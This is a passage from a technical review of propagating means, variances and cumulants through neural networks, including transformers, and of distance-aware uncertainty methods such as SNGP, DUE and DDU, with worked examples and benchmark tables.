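The compensation may even help. The training objective for regression penalizes the propagated variance in addition to the squared error. A rule that understates the variance weakens this penalty and lets the network fit the data more closely. That would explain why the diagonal version also had a smaller prediction error on the energy data, although Thompson and colleagues didn't test this. These networks also learn the noise variance for each input, which can make up for missing epistemic variance in the NLL.

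Some earlier comparisons couldn't show how much a better covariance approximation helps. Wright and colleagues found that their covariance series improved Bayesian training only modestly over DVI, and not on every dataset. On the Boston housing data, for example, the average log-likelihood was −2.31 instead of −2.33, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across data splits. They suggested that DVI's approximation might already be good enough, or that assuming independent weights limits the benefit. But their networks had a single hidden layer, exact inputs and independent weights, so the hidden units were independent and there was hardly any covariance to improve.

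Kuang and Lin tested propagation separately from training. They trained Bayesian networks by sampling, then compared each formula's results with a reference computed from a million samples of the trained weight distribution. On the two datasets they highlight, the series became more accurate with each added term, but the exact formulas were the most accurate. These networks also had a single hidden layer, so the differences probably came from the variances, for which the series converges slowly.

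Accurate propagation and good uncertainty estimates are therefore different goals. If a network was trained with a particular propagation rule, predicting with the same rule is safest, even if the rule is crude. The rule's accuracy matters more when the weight distribution comes from another method, such as sampling-based training, a Laplace approximation or dropout, because the weights were not trained to compensate for the rule's errors.

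Covariances can also help a network learn quickly from streaming data. In *Full-Covariance Smoothing of Bayesian Neural Networks for Online Adaptation*, Wright, Jing and colleagues (2026) update the weights after each observation, much as TAGI does, but keep the covariances between units. In one simulation, a robot arm picked up and placed objects while the directions of its controls rotated by 18 degrees every 60 samples. The full-covariance method succeeded in 80% of attempts, against 64% for TAGI and 63% for another diagonal method, KBNN.

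Even there, the uncertainty estimates didn't always improve. On a task of predicting the motion of a cart with a pole balanced on it, the full-covariance method had a smaller prediction error than KBNN (0.082 vs. 0.117) but a worse NLL (−4.79 vs. −5.71). On a simulated industrial plant, the full-covariance method was better on both measures. These networks had 50 units per layer. The computation for a layer with $n$ inputs and $m$ units grows as $n^2m^3$, so the method would soon become impractical for wider layers.

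### Cumulant propagation and rare events

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organization, uses similar mathematics for a different purpose. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a network with fixed, known weights over random Gaussian inputs. Here, as in batch normalization, an activation's variance measures how much it changes across inputs, not uncertainty about the prediction for a single input.

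Their method goes beyond Gaussians by tracking cumulants, a series of numbers that describe a distribution in increasing detail. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance. The third and higher cumulants are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution departs from that shape. The third reflects lopsidedness and the fourth the weight of the tails. For the hidden unit that outputs 0 or 2, the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean is 1, while a Gaussian with the same variance would give 3. The unit's fourth cumulant is therefore 1 − 3 = −2, which indicates lighter tails than a Gaussian's.

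A layer also has joint cumulants for groups of units, just as it has covariances for pairs. With 256 units, the table of joint third cumulants alone has nearly 17 million entries. The method passes all cumulants up to a chosen order through each layer. It computes them exactly for weighted sums and approximates them for the activation function with a truncated series that extends the one from Wright and colleagues. Wu and colleagues store the larger tables as combinations of smaller ones, which reduces computation by a factor of about $n$ for a layer of $n$ units.

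Sampling needs about $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ operations to reach a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$, because it takes $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of about $n^2$ operations each. Wu and colleagues prove that their method needs only about $n/\varepsilon^2$. The proof assumes random weights, a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and an error target of at most about $1/n^2$. In tests with ReLU networks 256 units wide, the method was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight hidden layers, it was less efficient than sampling when it included fourth-order cumulants.

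The error seems to grow roughly as $(L/n)^K$ for $L$ hidden layers and cumulants up to order $K$. With $K=4$, doubling the depth multiplies the error by 16, whereas the error of sampling doesn't depend on depth. The figures count arithmetic operations rather than running time, and in the current code minor operations take up most of the running time.

In these experiments, when Wu and colleagues took variances from the series instead of computing them exactly, the error stopped shrinking as the networks became wider. Computing the variances exactly therefore matters, but exact covariances between different units, like those of Kuang and Lin, would make little difference in this setting. A typical covariance in a wide random network is only about $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.06 for 256 units, so the first term of the series gives nearly all of it.

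The main motive for this work is to estimate the probability of rare catastrophes. If a system behaves dangerously on one input in a million, a few thousand test inputs will almost certainly miss the behavior, and ordinary training may miss it too. To imitate this situation, Wu and colleagues made the last layer of a random network output 1 only when its pre-activation exceeded 3. They compared cumulant propagation with sampling, using 5,695 samples so that both methods took a similar amount of computation. For probabilities of about 2 in a million, sampling was less accurate than guessing zero, while cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30%.

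Because the estimates are differentiable, one could in principle train a network to avoid a dangerous event that never appeared among its training examples. So far, Wu and colleagues have only trained a network 8 units wide to imitate a random one 16 units wide, and ordinary training was slightly more efficient. They suspect this is because their guarantees hold only for random weights, and training makes the weights less random.

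## Variance propagation in transformers and deep convolutional networks

Vision and language models have far more layers than most of the networks researchers developed propagation rules for. They also contain operations that those rules don't cover, mainly attention and layer normalization. Single-pass propagation now works in these models, but only by dropping nearly all covariances and correcting the resulting variances with held-out data.

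### Why the small-network rules fail

A transformer works on tokens, which are pieces of text or, in a vision transformer (ViT), square patches of an image. Each token has its own activations. The standard ViT-Base cuts a photograph into 196 patches and keeps 768 activations for each, about 150,000 in all. Storing one covariance matrix per token takes 768 times as much memory as storing the activations. A single covariance matrix covering all tokens takes 150,000 times as much, or about 90 gigabytes for one layer at four bytes per number.

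Attention lets each token collect information from the others. Three weight matrices turn the activations of each token into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The output for token $t$ is a weighted average of the values:

$$y_t=\sum_s a_{ts}\,v_s,\qquad a_{ts}=\mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t\cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. The attention weights $a_{ts}$ depend on the input, unlike ordinary weights. The rule for weighted sums assumes that weights and inputs vary independently, but queries and keys both come from the same activations. Their product is therefore quadratic in the input, and the softmax adds a further nonlinearity.

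Layer normalization (LayerNorm) subtracts the average over a layer's units and divides by their standard deviation. If the activations are random, this standard deviation is random too.

Depth makes these problems worse. Each of the 12 blocks in ViT-Base contains an attention layer and a small fully connected network, and a skip connection adds each one's output to the running activations. Assuming independence therefore omits a covariance term at each of 24 additions. In the earlier example of $x+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, one such omission lowered the computed variance from 2.34 to 1.34.

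Convolutional networks have a further source of correlation. A convolution uses the same weights at every position, so an error in one weight affects every position. ResNet-50 ends by averaging each channel over 49 positions. If the inputs were the same at all 49, errors in the convolution's weights wouldn't average out at all, but variance propagation would divide their variance by 49. Transformers also use the same value weights for every token.

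### A transformer block with fixed attention

In the method that later papers call Streamlining, Li and colleagues avoid the hardest step by treating the attention weights as exact. A block then works as follows:

1. Compute queries and keys from the mean activations and mean weights, and get the attention weights from these.
2. Give each value a mean and a variance with the rule for weighted sums.
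3. Average the value means with the attention weights, and add up the value variances with the squared attention weights.
4. At each skip connection, add the means and add the variances.
5. In LayerNorm, divide by the standard deviation of the mean activations, as if it were a constant.
6. In the fully connected part, use the rule for weighted sums and replace the activation function with its tangent.

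Suppose a token has attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on two tokens whose values have means 1 and 3 and each have variance 0.5. The output has mean 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 and variance 0.64 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.34.

One can also give the attention weights a variance. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* derives such a rule, in which each token contributes

$$\mathrm{Var}[a]\,\mu_v^2+a^2\,\mathrm{Var}[v]+\mathrm{Var}[a]\,\mathrm{Var}[v].$$

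With a variance of 0.01 for each attention weight, the example's output variance rises to 0.45. But attention weights sum to 1, so when one rises the other must fall, and accounting for this lowers the output variance to 0.39. In the paper, variances grew quickly with depth under this rule, because uncertainty in the attention weights multiplies uncertainty in the values. The paper therefore uses fixed attention weights too, which is also faster.

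Treating attention weights as fixed ignores uncertainty about which tokens matter. If two plausible settings of the network's weights produce attention to different parts of a photograph, that difference adds nothing to the computed variance of the attention output.

### Results on vision transformers and GPT-2

Li and colleagues treated weights as uncertain only in the last two blocks of a ViT, in either the attention layers or the fully connected layers. They fine-tuned these layers on each dataset and obtained the weight variances with IVON or the Laplace approximation. At the output, they scaled the variance by a single factor fitted on validation data and applied MacKay's approximation.

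The table compares one pass to 50 samples for IVON and uncertain attention layers. DTD contains photographs of textures, RESISC aerial images, and ImageNet-R drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | NLL, 50 samples | NLL, one pass | ECE, 50 samples | ECE, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.133 | 0.087 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.641 | 0.468 | 0.070 | 0.024 |
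| DTD | 1.091 | 1.006 | 0.075 | 0.040 |
| RESISC | 1.010 | 0.619 | 0.079 | 0.018 |
| ImageNet-R | 1.577 | 1.234 | 0.118 | 0.043 |

Accuracy differed by at most 0.3 percentage points. A single pass looks clearly better than sampling, which is odd because it approximates the average that sampling estimates. The most likely reason is the scaling factor, since Li and colleagues describe fitting one only for their own method. With the Laplace approximation, a single pass had a better NLL than sampling on three datasets and a worse one on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R.

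They also applied the method to GPT-2, with a Laplace approximation for the fully connected layers of the last four blocks. The three binary tasks were answering yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC), and deciding whether two sentences are equivalent (MRPC).

| Method | BoolQ accuracy | WiC accuracy | MRPC accuracy | BoolQ NLL | WiC NLL | MRPC NLL |
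|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 samples | 38.3% | 50.0% | 33.5% | 0.814 | 0.858 | 1.219 |
| Linearized Laplace | 69.8% | 61.1% | 71.0% | 0.650 | 0.730 | 0.660 |
| One pass | 64.1% | 50.0% | 66.5% | 0.684 | 0.719 | 0.629 |

These results are weak. Always assigning both answers a probability of 0.5 gives an NLL of 0.693, better than any of the three methods on WiC. On MRPC, the accuracies of sampling and the single pass add up to exactly 100%, as they would if one method always answered "yes" and the other always "no". The single pass and linearized Laplace start from the same mean logits, so the lost accuracy presumably comes from the variances, which affect the predicted class through the extended MacKay formula.

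The speed is more impressive. Processing one image at a time, the ordinary ViT took 3.7 milliseconds, the single pass 4.4, linearized Laplace 17 and sampling about 200. Keeping the covariances between the entries of each value vector raised the single pass's time to 14.7 milliseconds and changed the NLL by no more than 0.003. But a pass is this fast only if most blocks are exact. When Wieczorek and colleagues ran the same rules on networks trained entirely with IVON, a pass took 2.0 to 2.6 times as long as one sample.

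### Letting the variance change the mean

In Streamlining, the mean of every activation equals the value the mean network computes. Replacing the activation function $g$ with its tangent at the input mean $\mu$ gives an output mean of $g(\mu)$ whatever the variance, the fixed attention weights depend only on means, and LayerNorm divides by a number computed from means. The variance therefore can't affect the prediction until the last step, when the logits become probabilities.

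Wieczorek and colleagues change this in Calibrated Variance Propagation (CVP). They keep the fixed-attention rule but replace both of the other approximations. For activation functions they use moment formulas like those for ReLU. For GELU, the mean is

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{GELU}]=\mu\,\Phi(\mu/c)+\frac{\sigma^2}{c}\,\varphi(\mu/c),\qquad c=\sqrt{1+\sigma^2},$$

and the variance comes from the exact formula of Kuang and Lin. Suppose a pre-activation has mean 0 for two photographs, with a variance of 0.01 for one and 1 for the other. The tangent gives both activations a mean of 0, but the formula gives 0.004 and 0.28. The next layer therefore receives different means for the two photographs.

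For LayerNorm, CVP replaces the random variance across units, $s^2$, with its expected value. For a layer of $D$ units,

$$\mathbb E[s^2]=s^2(\mu)+\Big(1-\frac1D\Big)\,\bar\sigma^2,$$

where $s^2(\mu)$ is the variance across the units' means and $\bar\sigma^2$ is the average variance of a single activation. Uncertain activations scatter more widely around the layer's average than their means do, and the second term accounts for this. The factor $1-1/D$ appears because LayerNorm subtracts the layer's own average, which is also random.

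Once $s^2$ is a constant, LayerNorm is a weighted sum and the usual rule applies. For a unit with mean $\mu_i$ and fixed learned scale $\gamma_i$ and shift $\beta_i$, the output mean is

$$\gamma_i\,\frac{\mu_i-m(\mu)}{\sqrt{\mathbb E[s^2]+\epsilon}}+\beta_i,$$

where $m(\mu)$ is the average of the means and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

In a layer of 768 units with $s^2(\mu)=1$, a variance of 1 for each activation, and a learned scale of 1 and shift of 0, the expected $s^2$ is almost exactly 2. For a unit whose mean lies 2 above the layer's average, Streamlining gives an output mean of 2 and a variance of about 1, while CVP gives a mean of 2/√2 = 1.41 and a variance of about 0.5. With so many units, $s^2$ varies little if their errors are independent, so replacing it with its expected value loses little accuracy.

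The CVP paper describes Streamlining's variance after LayerNorm as too small in the main text but too large in an appendix figure. The formula supports the appendix because it divides by too small a number, which makes the result too large.

In a ViT, the last LayerNorm comes just before the output layer. At this LayerNorm, CVP's rule scales down the mean logits, apart from constant terms, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\mathbb E[s^2]}$. The rule thus acts like a temperature that rises with the variance of the activations, much as MacKay's formula does for a single logit.

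The same idea works for other normalization layers that compute their statistics from the input. Llama models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* uses the expected mean square in its variance rule but leaves the mean unchanged, because it aims to preserve the predictions of a finished model. Batch normalization doesn't need such a rule because its statistics are fixed.

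### When tangents are the better choice

Letting the variance change the mean, as moment matching does, doesn't always help. Li and colleagues compared moment matching with tangents on small fully connected networks with a Laplace approximation. Tangents gave a lower NLL on all four datasets, including handwritten digits (0.090, compared with 0.103) and photographs of clothing (0.435, compared with 0.463). Wieczorek and colleagues found the opposite in larger networks trained with IVON.

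The source of the weight variances may explain the difference, although neither team tested this. Immer and colleagues found that the Laplace approximation predicts more reliably with the linear model it assumes, and using tangents is a similar approach. IVON trains with randomly drawn weights, so a rule that reproduces their average prediction, including the effect on the means, suits it better.

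### Scaling factors for each layer

To correct the errors that still build up with depth, CVP multiplies the variance by a factor before each activation function and normalization layer, where the variance affects the mean. Wieczorek and colleagues keep the weights fixed and fit these factors together by minimizing the NLL on held-out data, using Adam for ten passes through the data.

Some of the fitted factors are extreme. The logit factor was above 100 on one benchmark and below 0.1 on another, so the corrected values are hard to interpret as the posterior's own variances. The factors can also compensate for a posterior that is too wide or too narrow, since they are fitted to improve predictions rather than to match sampling.

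### Six benchmarks

Wieczorek and colleagues tested CVP on ResNet-50 and on transformers with 1.8 to 228 million parameters, all trained with IVON. Three of the benchmarks test image classification. The others are NLVR2, which uses sentences about pairs of images, and two versions of VQAv2, in which the network answers questions about an image. The researchers used both ViLT and BEiT-3 for VQAv2.

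The table shows the share of inputs each method could answer with an error rate of at most 0.5%. The last column gives CVP's running time relative to one sample.

| Benchmark | Mean network | Four samples | Streamlining | CVP | CVP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 7.1% | 10.3% | 10.1% | 10.8% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-Base | 39.2% | 44.9% | 36.7% | 45.1% | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10, small ViT | 16.8% | 16.1% | 19.9% | 20.2% | 2.2 |
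| VQAv2, BEiT-3 | 13.8% | 15.6% | 13.8% | 17.3% | 2.3 |
| NLVR2, BEiT-3 | 8.5% | 14.0% | 8.2% | 14.6% | 2.5 |
| VQAv2, ViLT | 2.4% | 10.5% | 2.6% | 10.8% | 2.2 |

CVP has the highest value in every row, but several of its leads are smaller than the measurement uncertainty. On NLVR2, CVP's 14.6% is indistinguishable from the 14.0% for four samples, because both have standard errors of 2.6 percentage points. CVP's lead over Streamlining is more convincing at a limit of 1% errors, where CVP answered 23.5% of the inputs (standard error 1.0 points) and Streamlining answered 14.4% (2.2 points).

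Streamlining hardly improved on the mean network on the tasks that combine images and text. Wieczorek and colleagues attribute this to its single scaling factor, which can't change how inputs rank by variance. But because the variances differ between inputs, Streamlining could in principle still change how they rank by confidence. In these tests, it changed that ranking too little, or in the wrong way, to help.

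CVP was less successful on calibration. Another method had a lower ECE on four of the six benchmarks. The gap was small on ImageNet and NLVR2, where temperature scaling reached 1.21% and CVP 1.27%. On VQAv2 it was large:

| ECE on VQAv2 | Mean network | Temperature scaling | Four samples | CVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT-3 | 3.83% | 3.74% | 2.15% | 3.17% |
| ViLT | 7.72% | 7.68% | 2.06% | 3.69% |

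Sampling had the lowest ECE here, although it was the only uncertainty method that received no calibration data. Temperature scaling barely changed the ECE. A likely reason is that networks for VQAv2 give each possible answer its own sigmoid probability, and the fit minimizes the loss over all these answers, whereas ECE depends only on the most probable one.

These results don't show whether CVP would still be worth using for a team that can draw more samples. Wieczorek and colleagues used eight samples when choosing their training settings, but their result tables, including those in the appendix, stop at four. In tests by Li and colleagues, a ViT's results leveled off only at around 50 samples.

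They also didn't test whether CVP's variances detect out-of-distribution inputs or are useful for text generation. All their models choose from a fixed set of answers. Text generation would add a difficulty, because each generated word becomes part of the input for the next. Another limitation is that storing a variance for every weight and activation roughly doubles the memory a pass needs.

### What each component contributes

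Wieczorek and colleagues also removed the components of CVP one at a time. The results below are averages over the six benchmarks. They differ slightly from the main averages because they come from separate runs.

| Version | AURC (%) | Coverage at 0.5% risk | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CVP | 6.20 | 19.1% | 2.19 |
| Streamlining's LayerNorm rule | 6.34 | 16.3% | 2.06 |
| Tangents for activation functions | 6.29 | 17.4% | 3.52 |
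| One scaling factor, at the output | 6.48 | 16.6% | 2.24 |
| No scaling factors | 6.46 | 17.2% | 4.06 |
| Streamlining | 6.39 | 15.4% | 2.83 |
| Streamlining with factors for each layer | 6.35 | 15.6% | 2.87 |

The new LayerNorm rule matters most for coverage, although the old one gives a slightly better ECE. The scaling factors are just as important. Without them, the better formulas give an AURC of 6.46%, slightly worse than the mean network's 6.39%. Uncorrected errors that reach the means can evidently worsen the results.

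Adding the same factors to Streamlining helps very little because its variances don't influence the means, so the factors can change only the size of the output variance. CVP does better because it combines formulas that let the variance change the prediction with factors that keep the variance at a useful size.

### Updating a transformer one example at a time

*Kalman Bayesian Transformer* (Jing, Wright and colleagues, 2025) uses propagation to adapt a trained transformer to new data. It freezes the body of the model and replaces the final linear layer with a small Bayesian network. This network initially reproduces the old layer by passing each activation and its negative through ReLU and subtracting the second result from the first, since $x=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$.

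For each new example, the method propagates means and covariances forward, using the series by Wright and colleagues for ReLU and a tangent approximation for the softmax. It then updates the weights in a backward pass with the same kind of Gaussian formula as TAGI. The variance does not pass through any attention layer, so the method avoids the main difficulty of propagating variance in transformers.

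Jing and colleagues tested variance propagation on a tiny transformer that balances a pole on a cart. Once the model had learned to control one pole, they made the pole ten times as heavy and ten times as long. The Bayesian version kept only one example in memory at a time, yet it stabilized the new pole more often than ordinary retraining with a memory of 10 to 50 examples. The researchers don't claim an advantage over memories of 75 or 100 examples. The predicted uncertainty rose with the noise in the data, but matched it less closely when the noise was small.

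### Variance in generative models

Flow matching generates images, molecules and other data by moving random noise toward a realistic sample in small steps. A network computes the direction and speed of each step. *Flowing with Confidence* (de Kruiff, Coscia and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to the weights of selected layers and propagates the variance of this noise to the network's output at every step. A small extra network sets the amount of noise for each input and time.

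The sample follows the mean direction, and the method records the variance at each step, so the variance from one step doesn't become input variance for the next. The method adds 0.3% more arithmetic for a model of handwritten digits and 8% for a model of crystals, but more than triples it for a toy model.

The recorded variance filtered out bad samples well only on the toy problem, a two-dimensional checkerboard pattern. De Kruiff and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, for which a random order's score equals the share of target cases. On the checkerboard, comparing late with early variance scored 0.55, the same as an ensemble of five, while a random order scored 0.06. On digits, the same comparison scored 0.04, no better than random, and the ensemble scored 0.11. A classifier trained on the whole sequence of variances scored 0.09 on digits and 0.06 on crystals,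 where a random order scored 0.03.

The moment of highest variance was more useful. It tends to mark when a sample settles into one of several possible outcomes. To edit a generated crystal, de Kruiff and colleagues returned to this moment, added noise and reran the process from there. Edits made this way succeeded 6 to 17 percentage points more often than edits that started from a random moment, with the largest gains when the edit had to preserve or change the crystal's chemistry in a specified way.

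### Adding propagation to an existing model

For a classifier with a transformer or convolutional architecture, the steps are:

1. Get the weight variances from IVON if the model still has to be trained or fine-tuned, and otherwise from a Laplace approximation, perhaps only for the last few blocks.
2. Write a version of each layer that takes and returns means and variances. Use fixed attention weights, and add variances at skip connections. With IVON, use moment formulas for the activation functions and the expected variance for LayerNorm. With Laplace, try tangents first. Li and colleagues have released their implementation as a library called SUQ.
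3. Set all the variances to zero and check that the output equals that of the mean network.
4. Restore the variances and check each layer, and then the whole network, against sampling to find where the propagated variances begin to drift.
5. Put a scaling factor, initially 1, before each activation function and normalization layer. Fit the factors by minimizing the NLL on held-out data.
6. Average the softmax over a few hundred samples of the logits.
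7. On separate test data, compare the result with the mean network after temperature scaling and with as many weight samples as fit into the same running time. Run about 50 samples once as a reference.

Variance propagation is worth the extra time and memory if it improves the ranking of predictions, as measured by AURC or coverage at the required error rate.

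## Making variance grow away from the training data

Propagation rules pass on whatever variance the weights, the inputs or dropout supply, and none of these sources measures how unfamiliar an input is. Suppose a unit multiplies its only input by an uncertain weight, and all the training inputs were between 2 and 4. The output variance grows with the square of the input, so an input of 0 gives zero variance, even though no training input was near 0. Zero variance is correct if the output really is proportional to the input, but a weight posterior takes the form of the network as given and leaves out any uncertainty about it.

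Ensembles can also remain confident far from the training data. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) trained an ensemble on "two moons", a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. The ensemble was uncertain only along the boundary between the two classes. Its members had all generalized in nearly the same way, so they agreed even far from the data.

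### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. One chooses a prior mean for the function and a kernel, which gives the covariance between the function's values at any two points. The most common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

under which nearby points have similar values and distant points are almost independent. The length scale $\ell$ determines what counts as near.

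Take a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 1 and a length scale of 1, and suppose we observe the value 2 at $x=0$, without noise. The update is the same one that TAGI applies to weights. At a point whose covariance with the observation is $k$, the mean becomes $2k$ and the variance $1-k^2$:

| Distance from the observation | Covariance | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.76 | 0.22 |
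| 1 | 0.61 | 1.21 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

The variance is back at its prior value about three length scales away. It depends on where the observation lies but not on the observed value. A second observation at $x=2$ lowers the variance halfway between the two from 0.63 to 0.35. For any number of observations,

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x_*)]=k(x_*,x_*)-\mathbf k_*^\top K^{-1}\mathbf k_*,$$

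where $\mathbf k_*$ holds the covariances between the new point and the observations, and $K$ holds those among the observations.

For 50,000 training images, $K$ has 2.5 billion entries. Distances between raw images are also a poor measure of similarity, because shifting a photograph by a few pixels changes most of the pixel values but not what it shows. Researchers therefore approximate $K$ and measure distances between features, the activations in a late layer of a network.

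### Feature collapse

A network that learns to separate classes can discard everything else about its inputs. Van Amersfoort and colleagues give an example with two-dimensional inputs, where only the sign of the first coordinate determines the class. A good classifier can ignore the second coordinate and give (1, 1000) the same features as (1, 0), even if the second coordinate was never above 4 in training. They call this feature collapse. When an unfamiliar input has the same features as a familiar one, any score computed from those features is the same for both.

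Whether the classifier should ignore the second input depends on what that input measures. A value of 1000 should raise an alarm if the input is a medical measurement, but not if it is the temperature on a distant planet.

Putting a Gaussian process on top of the features can make the collapse worse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) traces this to a term in the training loss that grows with the determinant of the covariance matrix $K$, so the network can lower its loss by moving features closer together. For two training points with covariance $k$, the determinant is $1-k^2$, which falls from 0.98 when their features are two length scales apart to 0.22 when they are half a length scale apart.

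Collapse isn't inevitable, though. *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Huang, Li et al., 2020) reports that in many trained networks, unfamiliar inputs gather near a single point, away from the training features. The paper's explanation is that a randomly initialized network gives all inputs similar features. Training then moves the features of the training examples away from this starting point, and moves the features of dissimilar inputs less.

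### Distance-aware networks

A method is distance-aware if its uncertainty rises with an input's distance from the training data. Liu, Lin and colleagues argue in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) that good uncertainty estimates require this property. If one knows nothing about the labels of unfamiliar inputs, the prediction with the best worst case is a weighted average of the network's probabilities and equal probabilities for every class, where the weight on the network's probabilities is the chance that the input is familiar. For example, if a two-class network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the input has an even chance of being familiar, the average is 0.7, halfway between 0.9 and 0.5.

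To be distance-aware, a network needs an output layer that responds to distances between features, and features $h(x)$ that roughly preserve the distances between inputs:

$$L_1\lVert x-x'\rVert\;\le\;\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert\;\le\;L_2\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

The lower bound prevents feature collapse, and the upper bound keeps small, irrelevant changes to an input from moving its features far.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues built the first of these networks, DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification). It stores a centroid for each class, which is a running average of the features of that class's training examples, and measures uncertainty by the distance to the nearest centroid. A gradient penalty during training keeps the output about equally sensitive to changes in the input everywhere. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the penalty raised the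 AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927, but it also lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2% and made training take nearly four times as long. The researchers admit they can't fully explain why the penalty works, because features could still collapse in directions it doesn't control.

DUQ was also hard to train on larger problems. In *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022), a ResNet-50 reached reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet only after spectral normalization replaced the gradient penalty.

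Spectral normalization limits how far a layer's weight matrix can stretch any vector. Liu and colleagues use it in SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), which relies on skip connections to keep the outputs for different inputs from getting too close together. Suppose a block adds $g(x)$ to its input $x$, and $g$ changes by at most half the distance between two inputs. If the inputs are 1 apart, the block's outputs are between 0.5 and 1.5 apart. After ten such blocks, the guaranteed range is 0.001 to 58, which is very loose. In practice, the guarantee may not hold. The lower bound requires $g$ to change by less than the distance between the inputs, a limit below 1, but the 2021 paper by van Amersfoort and colleagues used a limit of 3 because lower values reduced accuracy. They also note that layers that shrink the image don't satisfy the bounds.

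SNGP's output layer approximates a Gaussian process with 1,024 random cosine functions of the features, followed by a linear layer with a Laplace approximation. Liu and colleagues tested SNGP's two components separately in BERT, an older language model. The task was to sort requests to a chatbot into 150 intents and recognize requests that fit none of them.

| Version | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
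| Ordinary BERT | 0.897 | 0.024 |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.922 | 0.037 |
| Gaussian process output only | 0.941 | 0.075 |
| SNGP (both) | 0.969 | 0.014 |

Each component improved detection, but calibration improved only when they were combined.

One weakness of SNGP is that, with enough training data, its variance shrinks even in regions without data. This happens because its output layer has a fixed number of weights, and a large enough dataset determines all of them. Van Amersfoort and colleagues showed this in 2021 on a toy regression problem with a gap in the training inputs. SNGP's interval in the gap was wide after 1,000 examples but as narrow as elsewhere after a million.

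Their own method, DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation), avoids this by using inducing points, a small set of learned reference points that stand in for the training data. In distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, DUE reached an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.940 for SNGP and 0.967 for an ensemble of five. A closely related method reached 0.959 with spectral normalization and 0.498, no better than chance, without it. But the two versions had different architectures, so spectral normalization may not explain the whole difference.

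### Scoring feature density

Distance awareness doesn't require activation variance. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (DDU; Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) trains an ordinary classifier with skip connections and spectral normalization, then fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. It flags an input if its features have low density under these Gaussians.

Suppose there is one feature, with a mean of 0 for cats and 5 for dogs and a standard deviation of 1 for both. A truck with a feature value of 9 is farther from the boundary at 2.5 than a typical dog, so the classifier is even more confident that it is a dog. But the training data is about 3,000 times less dense at 9 than at 5. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a longer paper on SNGP, treats distance from the boundary and distance from the training data as equally important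 measures of uncertainty.

DDU takes its class probabilities from the softmax because Gaussians that fit the features well don't generally give calibrated class probabilities. A density also can't show whether a familiar image is ambiguous. Mukhoti and colleagues compared AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with three sources of unfamiliar images:

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
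|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble of five, entropy | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DDU matched the ensemble with a single network, while DUQ did worse than the ordinary network throughout. On ImageNet-O, a set of images from classes outside ImageNet that researchers selected for being difficult, DDU scored 0.59 to 0.63 with residual networks, better than an ensemble of three, whose best scores were 0.55 and 0.58. With VGG-16, which has no skip connections, DDU fell to 0.52 and the ensemble reached 0.57.

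Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the reliability of such single-network methods depends on the architecture and on details of training.

### Gaussian Process Activations

DUQ, SNGP, DUE and DDU all constrain the features during training, which isn't possible for a finished network. Gaussian Process Activations (GAPA) leaves the weights alone and adds a distance-dependent variance to the activations. Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Pre-Trained Neural Networks via Activation-Level Gaussian Processes*, introduced the idea, including a variant that learns the kernel settings by gradient descent. The current version, from *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, needs no further training for classifiers. It works as follows:

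1. Run the training inputs through the network once and store the pre-activations of a chosen layer. This step needs no labels.
2. Compress the stored pre-activations into a smaller set of representative points, for example with k-means clustering.
3. Treat each unit's activation function as if it were unknown. Give it a Gaussian process prior whose mean is the original function $\phi$, and condition this on the values of $\phi$ at the stored points.
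4. For a new input, find the nearest stored points, 50 by default, and compute each unit's variance from them.
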